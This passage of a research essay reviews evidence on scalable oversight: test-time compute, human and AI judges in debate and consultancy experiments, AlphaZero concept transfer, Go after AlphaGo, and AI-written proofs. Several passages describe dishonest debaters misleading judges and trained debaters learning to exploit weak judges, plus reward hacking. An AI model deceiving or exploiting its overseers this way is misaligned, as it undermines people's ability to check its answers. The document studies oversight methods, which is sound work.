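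The agent tasks are weaker evidence than they look. In the app workflows, the models were supposed to draft several plans, choose one and carry it out, but some often failed to produce a usable plan or choice. One model failed this way on 159 of 160 tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that such results mostly measure whether a model can follow the procedure, and don't show how much it would gain from comparing plans properly.

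They could separate two reasons why extra attempts fail. A model's final accuracy is the product of two probabilities:

*P(correct submission) = P(at least one correct attempt) × P(choosing it, given that there is one)*.

Given three attempts at each of 60 mathematics problems, the model Qwen3-Next found the right answer to 38. It then chose the right answer for only 30 of those, one fewer than it had solved with a single attempt. The extra computation produced correct answers that the model failed to recognize.

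The programming problems came with a few public examples of what a correct program should do. Among 98 sets of attempts that contained both correct and faulty programs, choosing the program that passed the most examples gave a correct one 94 times. Having the model think again and choose for itself gave a correct one 78 times, even with its first program used whenever it failed to choose. Testing the programs against the examples also took less computation.

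Revision has a similar weakness. If a model starts with accuracy *p*, corrects a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*.

If revising corrects 10 percent of a model's mistakes and spoils 5 percent of its successes, it improves the results only when the model was right less than two-thirds of the time at first. When Flash regularly reviewed its own progress in the app workflows, the number it completed fell from 78 to 55.

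Yang and colleagues' experiment can't rule out that a weaker model would eventually catch up, because it raised the budget only to four times the original, far less than the 225-fold exchange that the Hex results imply. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) ran eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems. Performance kept rising with the budget when they used the best method for each budget, and no single method was best everywhere. But performance may still level off below a stronger model's, or rise too slowly to justify the larger budget.

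There also seems to be a minimum level of competence below which longer reasoning is a poor use of computation. *Kinetics* (2025) puts it at about 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Among the models it compared, only those with 14 or 32 billion parameters benefited from chains of reasoning longer than 10,000 tokens, or word fragments. For models with 1.7 or 4 billion, switching to a larger model was the better use of computation well before that length. The exact threshold comes from one family of models and will change as training improves, but the pattern fits Snell's result that extra computation is worthwhile only when a model already has some ability to do the task.

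### Where people and machines differ

The human and machine results show the same pattern in who benefits from extra time. It helps a lot when a reader has only skimmed the story or a model solves a problem on one attempt in three, but far less when a chemist faces a graduate physics question or a model has never completed a task of that kind. The returns also seem to shrink as time increases in chess, Raven's matrices and language models.

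The two studies appear to disagree about hard problems. Moxley's players gained most from extra thinking in difficult positions, while Snell's small model gained least from extra computation on the hardest questions. The results probably differ because "hard" meant different things. A serious player could calculate a solution to Moxley's difficult positions in five minutes, whereas the small model almost never got Snell's hardest questions right. How much extra time helps depends on how difficult the problem is for the particular person or model.

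There is a more genuine disagreement about whether reconsidering helps. Chess players at both levels improved on their first idea by reconsidering it. Yang and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, note that language models rarely reason better after correcting themselves without outside feedback, and sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. Perhaps chess players do better because they can generate their own feedback by imagining how the opponent would reply.

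Still, a model that computes for longer is only loosely comparable to a person who thinks for longer. When a model makes separate attempts at a problem, each starts from scratch, as if a person forgot every failure before trying again. The attempts can also run side by side, so a hundred may take no longer than one. A long chain of reasoning is a closer match, but nobody knows how many tokens correspond to an hour of human thought. Seeing a clock also doesn't make a model rush, whereas Gonthier's students did worse under a time limit even though they had no need to hurry.

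Comparing a small model with a large one also mixes up two of the gaps that matter for oversight, knowledge and reasoning ability. The small model usually has less of both, so when extra computation lets it catch up, it isn't obvious which gap the computation made up for. Longer reasoning may recover a step the model skipped, but it is unlikely to supply a fact that was never in the training data, such as a compound's boiling point.

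The greatest difference is that people learn while they work. The models in these experiments had fixed parameters, so a month of computing on one chemistry problem would give a model no new knowledge beyond its notes. A physicist who spent the same month on the problem would read about reaction mechanisms, ask a colleague, and understand the next chemistry problem better. A model's plateau is therefore weak evidence that a human overseer would get stuck at the same point, but an overseer with only two hours for each verdict will not have time to learn much.

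## Do methods that help rushed or uninformed judges help less able ones?

Rushed readers gain far more from extra time than people working outside their field do. But an overseer would also have help, and the same help might work for both groups. Bowman and colleagues made the most direct comparison by giving non-experts the same chatbot when they lacked time and when they lacked knowledge.

In the time-gap task, people had five minutes to answer a QuALITY question about a 5,000-word story. In the knowledge-gap task, they had unlimited time to answer questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams for students and professionals. The chatbot was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, but it often made mistakes. Four people per task each answered 100 questions alone and another 100 with the chatbot.

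| Percentage of correct answers | Stories, five minutes | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 48.6 | 57.2 |
| Four people alone, voting | 50.0 | 66.0 |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| One person with the chatbot | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Four people with the chatbot, voting | 86.0 | 78.0 |
| Reference score | 93.5 | 90.0 |

The reference score for the stories comes from readers with no time limit. The one for the exam questions is only an estimate by MMLU's makers of how well a committee of experts would do.

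With the chatbot, both groups were right about 76 percent of the time. The rushed readers, who started lower, gained 28 percentage points, and the exam group gained 18. The chatbot closed 63 percent of the distance to the reference score for the rushed readers and 55 percent for the exam group. On these numbers alone, a time limit looks like a reasonable stand-in for missing knowledge.

But the two groups checked the chatbot in different ways. Rushed readers asked it for a quotation containing the answer, or searched the story for an unusual term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun". The exam group had no text to search. They asked the chatbot to define terms before showing it the question, or asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing its memory in between, to see whether it contradicted itself. They also learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic.

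A quotation lets the reader compare the chatbot's answer with the evidence. A consistency test catches a chatbot that is unsure, but not one that has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time.

This may explain why voting helped the story group more than the exam group. Bowman and colleagues combined the four people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones. Among people who had the chatbot, voting raised accuracy by 9 points for the stories but by less than 3 for the exam questions. If the four had made their mistakes independently, a vote would have been right more than 90 percent of the time in both groups. The exam group's mistakes must have overlapped heavily, as expected of people who relied on the same adviser and couldn't check it.

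That fits the earlier prediction that outmatched judges make systematic errors, but the support is weak because the samples are small and voting barely helped the rushed readers when they had no chatbot.

The chatbot also affected the two groups' confidence differently. Working alone, the exam group was 54 percent confident on average and right 57 percent of the time. With the chatbot, they were 80 percent confident and right 75 percent of the time. The rushed readers were too cautious alone, averaging 38 percent confidence but answering correctly 49 percent of the time. With the chatbot, they were 75 percent confident and right 77 percent of the time. Combined answers given with the highest possible confidence were right 88 percent of the time for the stories and 81 percent for the exam questions. The difference, about 11 mistakes in 89 answers compared with 16 in 84, could easily be due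 to chance.

Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task but excluded one from each set of results because that person did better alone than the chatbot did. One of them answered 84 percent of the exam questions correctly and seemed to be unusually good at trivia. The other, a very fast reader, answered 89 percent of the story questions correctly in five minutes each. Reading 5,000 words in that time means reading 1,000 words a minute, three to six times the ordinary speed, so the time limit put this reader at almost no disadvantage. Excluding them was reasonable, since sandwiching requires judges who do worse than the model, but it also removed the two people the chatbot was least likely to help.

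### Hiding the story from the judge

Bowman and colleagues' chatbot had no incentive to mislead. Debate is meant for advisers that may have such an incentive. Debate arguments did not help the rushed judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments. Michael and colleagues had more success with debate, using the same collection of stories, when they hid the text from judges instead of limiting their time.

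Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Judges picked the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, although the average debate revealed only 3.5 percent of the story. Michael and colleagues estimated that the best possible score was about 92.5 percent, because some questions had disputable answers.

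A judge who knows nothing about the story is right half the time by guessing, so almost any honest quotation should help. The 10-point advantage over consultancy is therefore more informative than the 34-point advantage over guessing. The advantage over consultancy had a p-value of 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 percent of the time.

Hiding the text may not be the only reason debate worked here and not for the rushed judges. Michael and colleagues also used experienced debaters who answered each other over several rounds. When they replaced the debaters with GPT-4, judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with consultancy. GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers and often reused quotations.

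Even with the text hidden, some errors came from the judges' own reasoning. In 38 percent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29 percent, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition. The most common problem, in 46 percent, was that the honest debater didn't use important evidence. A better debater could supply that evidence to any judge, but it would help less if the judge couldn't follow the argument.

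Khan and colleagues repeated the hidden-text design with AI debaters in 2024. Debate raised AI judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 percent and human judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 percent. Ansh Radhakrishnan had reported promising results in a 2023 update on Anthropic's debate research, which also used QuALITY and included training both the debaters and the judge.

Kenton and colleagues noticed a weakness in Khan and colleagues' results. Judges had done better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, as Parrish and colleagues' judges had. Most of the benefit therefore seemed to come from the tool that verified the quotations, and Kenton and colleagues thought an overseer of advanced AI might not have one. They still saw advantages in QuALITY because the experimenter controls exactly what the judge can see, the questions are answerable, and the wrong options are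 plausible.

### Nine tasks with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate would also help when the judge could see everything the debaters could. They used 128 two-option questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In another five, the debaters and the judge had the same information. These five covered exam questions, graduate science, common misconceptions, logic, and school mathematics problems whose proposed solutions were short computer programs. The ninth task used images, which everyone could see.

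In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters. The judges were another copy of the same model and three weaker models (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B).

When the text was hidden, every judge except Gemma did better with debate than alone. All of them did better still when they could read the text themselves, so debate was an imperfect substitute for reading it.

The benefit mostly disappeared in the five text-only tasks where nothing was hidden. Debate made Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate, though Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so in its case there was no gap to close. Debate made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy and improved GPT-3.5's (p = 0.037). The GPT-3.5 result is only weak evidence, because four tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19 percent of the time even if debate had no effect on any judge. Debate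 also made no significant difference to accuracy on the task with images.

Debate beat consultancy on text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. But a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time can make a judge less accurate than having no adviser would, so this result doesn't show that debate helps.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer, 12 of them about logic. The logic task gives invented facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks which of two chains of deductions is right. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of the 12 logic debates. In many of these debates, the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this information.

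The earlier prediction was that a rushed judge could check a rebuttal but an outmatched judge might not be able to. These logic debates fit the prediction about outmatched judges, although the judge here was as capable as the debaters. The sample also contains only mistakes, so it can't show how often rebuttals work.

Having judges think more before answering didn't help either. When Kenton and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. They suspected that weaker judges followed their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning. Three rounds of debate were also no better than one. These results resemble the plateau on the curve *a(t)*, but the extra reasoning was a single short passage, so they don't show what much longer thinking would do.

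In real use, an AI would normally argue for whichever answer it preferred. Kenton and colleagues examined this case by selecting the consultancies in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. In the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, its choice was correct 84 percent of the time. Judges were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. In the matching debates, they caught many more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers.

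### The same science questions with and without an explanation

Hidden-text tasks use different questions from the others, which complicates the comparison. Kenton and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using GPQA's graduate science questions in both groups. In one version, the debaters could see and quote an expert's explanation of the right answer, but the judge couldn't see it. In the other, nobody had the explanation. The first version creates an access gap, while in the second the judge's disadvantage comes from knowing less or reasoning less well.

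But the explanation also gives the debaters the right answer, which they might otherwise be unsure of or get wrong. If judges benefit more in the hidden-text version, that could be because their disadvantage is easier to overcome or because their advisers are better informed.

The comparison also has limited statistical power. If a judge is right about 70 percent of the time, a sample of 128 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points. Kenton and colleagues ran their significance tests on groups of tasks, which gives more precise results but doesn't test GPQA separately.

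GPQA was difficult for weaker judges in other work too. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports that debate between stronger models did not help with these questions when neither the debaters nor the judge had special training. The dataset was too small to train a judge on.

On other questions with no hidden text, trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini judges gained about 6 percentage points from debate, but an untrained GPT-3.5 judge did no better with any of the debaters than a judge who saw no debate. According to the same post, training a judge on debaters of widely varying skill also failed.

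### Solutions that the judge can check

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. One AI, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle and argued for it. Another copy of the same AI, the critic, then argued that the solution was right or wrong, according to its own assessment. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, an open form of consultancy, had the same proposer but no critic.

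They scored judges by a measure called macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for approving everything. Each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", gets a score

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*,

where *P* is the share of solutions given that label that deserve it, and *R* is the share of solutions deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 percent of solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is 70 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41 percent, because it never finds a faulty solution.

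| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
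| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The two figures for the larger Qwen pair come from different instructions to the judge. The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes are not. Where debate helped, the share of faulty solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet debate helped it judge solutions by a model that solved five in eight. This is good evidence that debate can help a less able judge who already has all the relevant material. But these puzzles are particularly well suited to such a judge because each comes with worked examples, on which the judge can test a proposed rule it couldn't have discovered itself.

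The difference in solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited. Debate helped the larger Qwen pair, whose solve rates were 8.5 points apart, but not the smaller pair, whose rates were 13 points apart. Elasky and colleagues found that success instead depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from faulty ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims.

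In transcripts where the judge reached the right verdict, judges in the three successful pairs did their own checking at least 78 percent of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of such transcripts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It tended to summarize the critic's statement as testimony.

A simple formula shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a judge who is right with probability *u* adopts the verdict of a critic who is right with probability *c* in a share *v* of cases, and otherwise does as well as before. The judge's accuracy is then

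*u + v(c − u)*.

Suppose a judge is right 60 percent of the time and a critic 90 percent. If the judge can check and adopt the critic's verdict in 80 percent of cases, the judge's accuracy rises to 84 percent. If the judge can do so in only 10 percent of cases, it rises to 63 percent. A critic no more accurate than the judge would not raise the judge's accuracy in either case.

A rushed reader can check almost any quotation from a short story, so *v* is already high. Experiments with rushed readers therefore provide little evidence about judges for whom *v* is low. Elasky and colleagues' gpt-oss judge made little use of the critic even though it could see the entire problem.

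Five pairs of models are too few to establish this explanation. Both conditions failed together in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the results can't show which mattered more. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal summarized the finding as a minimum level of capability that the judge needs. That explanation is somewhat different, since the paper reports that a judge's raw capability did not predict whether debate would help.

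The critic also never had to defend a verdict it thought was wrong. Judges who adopt a sincere critic's verdict will gain whenever the critic is better than they are, but the same habit would be dangerous if the critic were trying to deceive them. Elasky and colleagues called the procedure debate, but a single opening criticism gave the full benefit, and later rebuttals had no measurable effect.

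### Members of the public judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who lack knowledge of a subject. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a subject such as supersonic aircraft, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it (p = 0.028). In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

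The full study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. The percentages for the debate condition correspond to 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 (57.6 percent) were right afterwards. The margin of error for a group that size is about 10 points, so the score after the debate isn't clearly better than guessing.

The debate group's low starting accuracy also makes the result harder to interpret. If debate only made people unsure and they guessed again, their accuracy would rise from 41 percent to about 50 without anyone having learned the truth. That could account for roughly half of the improvement. The consultancy group started at 51 percent, so guessing again would not have raised its accuracy.

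Still, some of Carro and colleagues' other results suggest that people did learn something. Accuracy was 61 percent across a larger pool of judgments made after debates, but 74 percent among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, so these judges had some idea of when they were right. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Pooling verdicts therefore seemed to help these judges, although it did not help the exam group with the chatbot.

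The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. Among judges given no artificial beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72 to 48 percent.

The title of Carro and colleagues' paper contrasts humans with weaker AI models, but the two groups had different disadvantages. Before the debate, the human participants did no better than chance, while Sonnet and GPT-5.2 already chose the right statement about 85 percent of the time and so had little knowledge gap for debate to close. Gemma's result is harder to explain this way, because debate made it much less accurate even though it had plenty of room to improve. It may have been too weak to use the arguments, like the Gemma judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

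### Judges, debaters and the size of the gap

The experiments with time limits used human judges, while most of the evidence on skill gaps comes from AI judges, so the two are hard to compare. A person can read a debate without special practice, but developers train language models mainly to answer questions directly. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their models were at a disadvantage because judging debates was unfamiliar to them. The gain from training the GPT-3.5 judge supports this. When debate doesn't help a weak AI judge, the cause may therefore be a gap in skill that debate can't close, or just a lack of practice at judging.

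Michael and colleagues' human judges often stopped a debate after one round, before either side could answer the other, and they were overconfident in the verdicts they felt surest about. More practice as a judge might fix both problems, but it would be much less likely to teach a judge a subject such as graduate chemistry.

The results also depend on the debaters. Most of the AI debaters in these experiments were general-purpose models instructed to debate but not trained for it. Developers had also trained many of them to be honest, which may have made them poor advocates for false answers. Debate's designers intended it as a training method, in which models learn what persuades the judge. Such training could make honest debaters better at explaining a flaw, but it could also teach dishonest ones which mistakes the judge tends to make.

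Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite more recent work by Kenton's group in which training through debate reduced reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without doing what its developers wanted, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. These results are more relevant to future oversight than tests of untrained debaters, but they don't compare rushed judges with less able ones.

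The size of the gap may matter as much as its type. When nothing is hidden from the judge, one as capable as the debaters has little to gain from them, and one as weak as Gemma 7B may not be able to use what they tell it. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, the judges that benefited on such tasks were between these extremes. Engels and colleagues found that debate and other oversight methods succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

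## Do AI models use concepts people lack, and can people learn them?

The debate experiments varied what judges could see, what they knew and how well they reasoned, but the case for a difference in kind depends mostly on the assumption that a very capable AI will use concepts its overseers lack. Board games are a good place to check this, because programs have beaten the best human players for years.

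In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched a Google DeepMind chess program for concepts that people lack. The program, AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself and never studied a human game. The researchers then tried to teach the concepts they found to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

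A program can surpass people through computing power, better reasoning about things people already know, or knowledge people don't have. Computing power resembles the advantage of having more time, so Schut and colleagues set it aside. They studied the other two together, so it is hard to tell from their results whether the grandmasters lacked skill or concepts.

### Looking for concepts inside AlphaZero

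AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves for a given position, with a search through possible continuations of the game. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in the space of these activations. The further a position's activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

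To find concepts that nobody had named, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. Let *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> be the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> the activations after *t* moves of a rejected one. They looked for a vector *v* with

*v · z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> > *v · z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step *t*,

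and preferred vectors whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero and keeps the concept simple. If the chosen line gave White's pieces more freedom at every step, for example, *v* might represent piece activity. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

This produces many candidates, most of them familiar or useless. The researchers concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, because the program had probably learned the concepts behind those disagreements late.

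The researchers also required each concept to be teachable to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. This choice of student alone removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. The student trained on some of those positions and was then tested on new ones illustrating the same concept. Students that trained this way improved much faster than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student had reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of ordinary self-play.

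The last filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if, for any number of directions, a combination from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than a combination of the same size from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

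In one late layer of AlphaZero's network, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and grandmasters' games spanned 7,857, about 5 percent fewer. The difference gives a rough idea of how much of AlphaZero's chess might be missing from human play, though a direction need not be a concept. Players may also know a concept that is missing from their games because they fail to see when it applies.

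### Teaching four world champions

Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

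| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. On average, they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the improvement would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so it is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

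One of the puzzles shows what the grandmasters were missing. The grandmaster made a natural developing move, placing a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the black king, because the pawn has advanced. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

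The unfamiliar part of this concept was giving up the queen for a slow, long-term advantage and preparing the sacrifice with a detour that seems to achieve nothing. Any grandmaster already knows how to provoke a weakness and has seen queen sacrifices. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and described a related idea as useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combined known ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess, and are hard to put into words without oversimplifying.

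AlphaZero used patterns that world champions had missed, but the champions already knew the ideas that made up those patterns. Their disadvantage looks at least as much like a skill gap as a concept gap. This supports a weaker version of the concept gap than that of the physician in 1820, who had no idea of bacterial infection.

The grandmasters may also have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, they might have just looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think top players are less susceptible to it because they search for unobvious ideas all the time. The researchers compared their AI students with others trained on random positions, but made no such comparison for the grandmasters. Chance differences in the difficulty of the puzzles could also have affected the results.

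The grandmasters still missed about half the puzzles after studying, but this doesn't show that they had learned all they could. They had limited time for the study, and Schut and colleagues think unlimited time could lead to deeper insights. The researchers also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies.

### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

A much larger natural experiment began in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol at Go. Its move 37 in the second game became famous because AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. In 2017 Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a later version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying that "not a single human has touched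 the edge of the truth of Go".

The quality of human Go players' decisions stayed roughly constant for 66 years before 2016 and then rose, according to a Scientific American report on research by Minkyu Shin and colleagues. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, such new moves had been worse on average than familiar ones.

*Computers and chess masters* summarizes two further findings that suggest access to the programs caused the improvement. Choi and colleagues found that the improvement began when a free AlphaGo-style program came out in early 2017, and that younger players gained much more than older ones. Shin's group found that players with access to the new program improved, but found no significant improvement among Go players in the Korean army, who had no access.

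The gains leveled off in less than two years, at about two percentage points of decision quality. Scientific American's account suggests that this may not have been enough to beat the programs consistently. Players therefore seem to have plateaued below the programs' level, even though they could consult them every day. The programs mostly show which move is best without explaining why, so players might have improved further with a better teacher.

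It is also unclear how much the players understood. Human moves have matched the programs' moves much more often since 2017, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that people are copying the programs' solutions and passing them on. A player can memorize a good opening without knowing why it works, but an overseer who has memorized an AI's past plans can't necessarily judge a new one. However, Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, cites work in which Shin's group argues that the programs have improved players' reasoning as well as given them moves to copy.

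Beheim's own analysis of 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024, found that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in how games open. Human players had produced a burst of new openings in the early twentieth century. Beheim's finding may not contradict the rise in new moves that Shin and colleagues reported, because his measures focus on the first two moves, where there is little room for a new idea. A change in how players continue from a familiar opening would hardly show up.

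### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught by example partly because they had no words for the concepts they were teaching. Describing a new concept in ordinary language would make it sound like an old one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that people should invent words for the ones they don't share. Some of these words would let people explain a human concept to a machine precisely, and others would name machine concepts that people need to learn.

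A useful new word must be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to be informative. "Good move" applies to every chess puzzle, so it is too general to explain any of them, while a word for one exact arrangement of pieces would almost never apply. In a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues gave a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

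People already have the concepts of length and variety, so the demonstration shows them conveying a human idea to a machine more exactly. That is useful for controlling models, but it doesn't test whether people can learn a machine's concepts, which an overseer needs to do. A name for such a concept would only be a start. Given the word "bacterium", the physician in 1820 would still have needed a microscope and a good deal of explanation before using the concept to judge a treatment.

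### Proofs that are correct but hard to understand

Mathematics offers a test outside games. *AI versus mathematics?* (Plus Maths, 2026) reports that it became clear around mid-May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest open problems. Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, so their reactions give some idea of how well experts can follow a stronger reasoner.

In September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", meaning that the speeds in the equations become infinite (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

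Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) described mathematicians who accepted the 166-page proof but had learned little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it didn't show which parts were important, which were routine, or how the idea connected to other work, but he expected it to help the field "after some serious re-writing".

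These complaints are about the writing, and they don't show whether the proof contains new ideas or a long combination of old ones. Mathematicians may have been close to much of it already. Martin Hairer, another mathematician NPR interviewed, said everyone expected this Millennium Prize problem to be solved next. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on it with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, believes OpenAI had learned of their approach. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. If Buckmaster is right, people may have supplied some of the central ideas.

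The other well-known case is multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster one, and by 2026 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. In early October, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. On November 24 it published a 111-page proof that no method can do better (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Many researchers had hoped that the lowest possible exponent was 2.

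Specialists seem to have understood the October result within weeks, at least the half that gives a faster method. By October 27, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had published a guide to the result, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, whose title indicates that it also contains an explicit version of the method. Rafael Pass published an independent proof, according to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026). The proof that nothing faster exists is longer and much more recent.

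NPR spoke to mathematicians only two weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof appeared, so it would be unfair to conclude that the proof is further beyond human understanding. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof of a blowup, with heavy help from AI. Their proof is for a fluid with no outside force acting on it, whereas OpenAI's allows one. People working with AI can evidently still make progress on the problem, but this doesn't show how many of them understand OpenAI's proof.

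### Checking a proof and understanding it

Strassen's method gives a small example of how checking and understanding come apart. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices the ordinary way takes eight multiplications, and Strassen used seven. Suppose the top row of the first matrix is *p*, *q* and the right-hand column of the second is *r*, *s*. The top right entry of the answer should be *pr* + *qs*. Strassen gets it from two products:

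*p*(*r* − *s*) + (*p* + *q*)*s* = *pr* − *ps* + *ps* + *qs* = *pr* + *qs*.

Each of these two products also helps compute another entry, and similar sharing brings the total down to seven. Anyone who knows school algebra can check all four entries in a few minutes. They will then be certain that seven multiplications are enough, but they may have no idea how Strassen found the products or whether six would be enough.

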